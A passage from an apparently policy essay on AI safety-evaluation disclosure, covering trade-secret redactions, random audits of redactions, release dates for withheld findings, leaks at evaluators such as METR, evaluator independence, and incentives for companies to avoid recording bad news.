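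Hattingh argues that neither proposal can safely wait, because US law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a law letting the government publish Monsanto's pesticide data took the company's property if the company had submitted the data under a promise of secrecy. Data submitted without that promise had no such protection. If lawmakers for years let AI companies redact whatever they call a trade secret, the companies may later argue that they relied on that permission.

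A public body wouldn't need to read everything. Suppose a company makes 60 redactions, 12 of them without a good reason, and an official reads six at random. The chance of finding at least one bad redaction is

1 − C(48, 6) / C(60, 6) ≈ 75%.

If only two of the 60 cuts are bad, the chance falls to 19%. Random checks are therefore a good way to catch habitual concealment, but they would probably miss a single serious case. An official would be more likely to find such a case by also reading the five cuts that mattered most to the report's conclusions.

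### Release dates

For the third test, the most useful rule makes withheld material public by default. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify something. If they can't choose an earlier date, they must use ten years, unless the information is sensitive enough to need longer. Ten years is far too long for AI, because a model may be obsolete within a year.

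An event is often a better trigger for publication than a date because it can mark the end of the hazard. A company might promise to publish an attack 90 days after it fixes the flaw or retires the model. It could delay publication by keeping the model in service for one obscure customer, so the promise should include a final date, perhaps after two years, that the company can extend only by giving a new written reason. Outsiders could then count the extensions and check whether unfavourable findings get more of them. A company could still choose a release date that falls just after a share sale, so it should set the interval for all its findings before it knows what they are.

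The drawbacks are that someone has to reread old material and a few attacks will still work. Keeping the text, which is all that SB 53 requires, isn't enough, because independent testers can't find out whether the attack ever worked if the company deletes the old model.

### Leaks, staff time and dependence

All of these measures give more people access to sensitive material, and attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. A government office with unredacted reports from every company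 would be a more attractive target, which is a reason to let officials read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only the log.

Staff time is a smaller problem for large companies than for the evaluators who check them. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years, for one company. Yearly assessments of that size at ten companies would need about 20 full-time evaluators, and people who understand these systems are scarce and well paid elsewhere.

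Evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess is harder to fix. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess, but friendships, unlike equity, don't show up in financial records.

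METR acknowledges that in its pilot it was slow to contest redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. This works well for open reports but badly for heavily redacted ones, where readers most need to know whether the evaluator was tough enough. A law that guaranteed access and had a public body choose the evaluator would address the problem more directly, but the quality of the work would then depend on that body's judgment.

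The most troubling objection is that people may stop writing bad news down. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR is concerned that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. Suppose a company has 50 alarming findings, writes up 45 and publishes 25. Its recorded withholding rate is 20 of 45, or 44%. Under a strict new rule, staff write up only 30 of the 50 and the company publishes 24. The recorded rate falls to 6 of 30, or 20%, so the company looks far more open even though it has published one fewer finding.

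Automatic logs help because they can record that someone ran a test even if nobody writes a memo about it. Interviews also help, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, but many suppressed findings would be less serious than that.

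Lawmakers could also make it safer for companies to disclose safety findings. US pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them unless they concern crimes or accidents. An AI company might record more of its safety findings if plaintiffs couldn't use them against it in court. The protection should cover only findings that the company published promptly, because otherwise it would be unfair to people harmed while the company kept a finding to itself.
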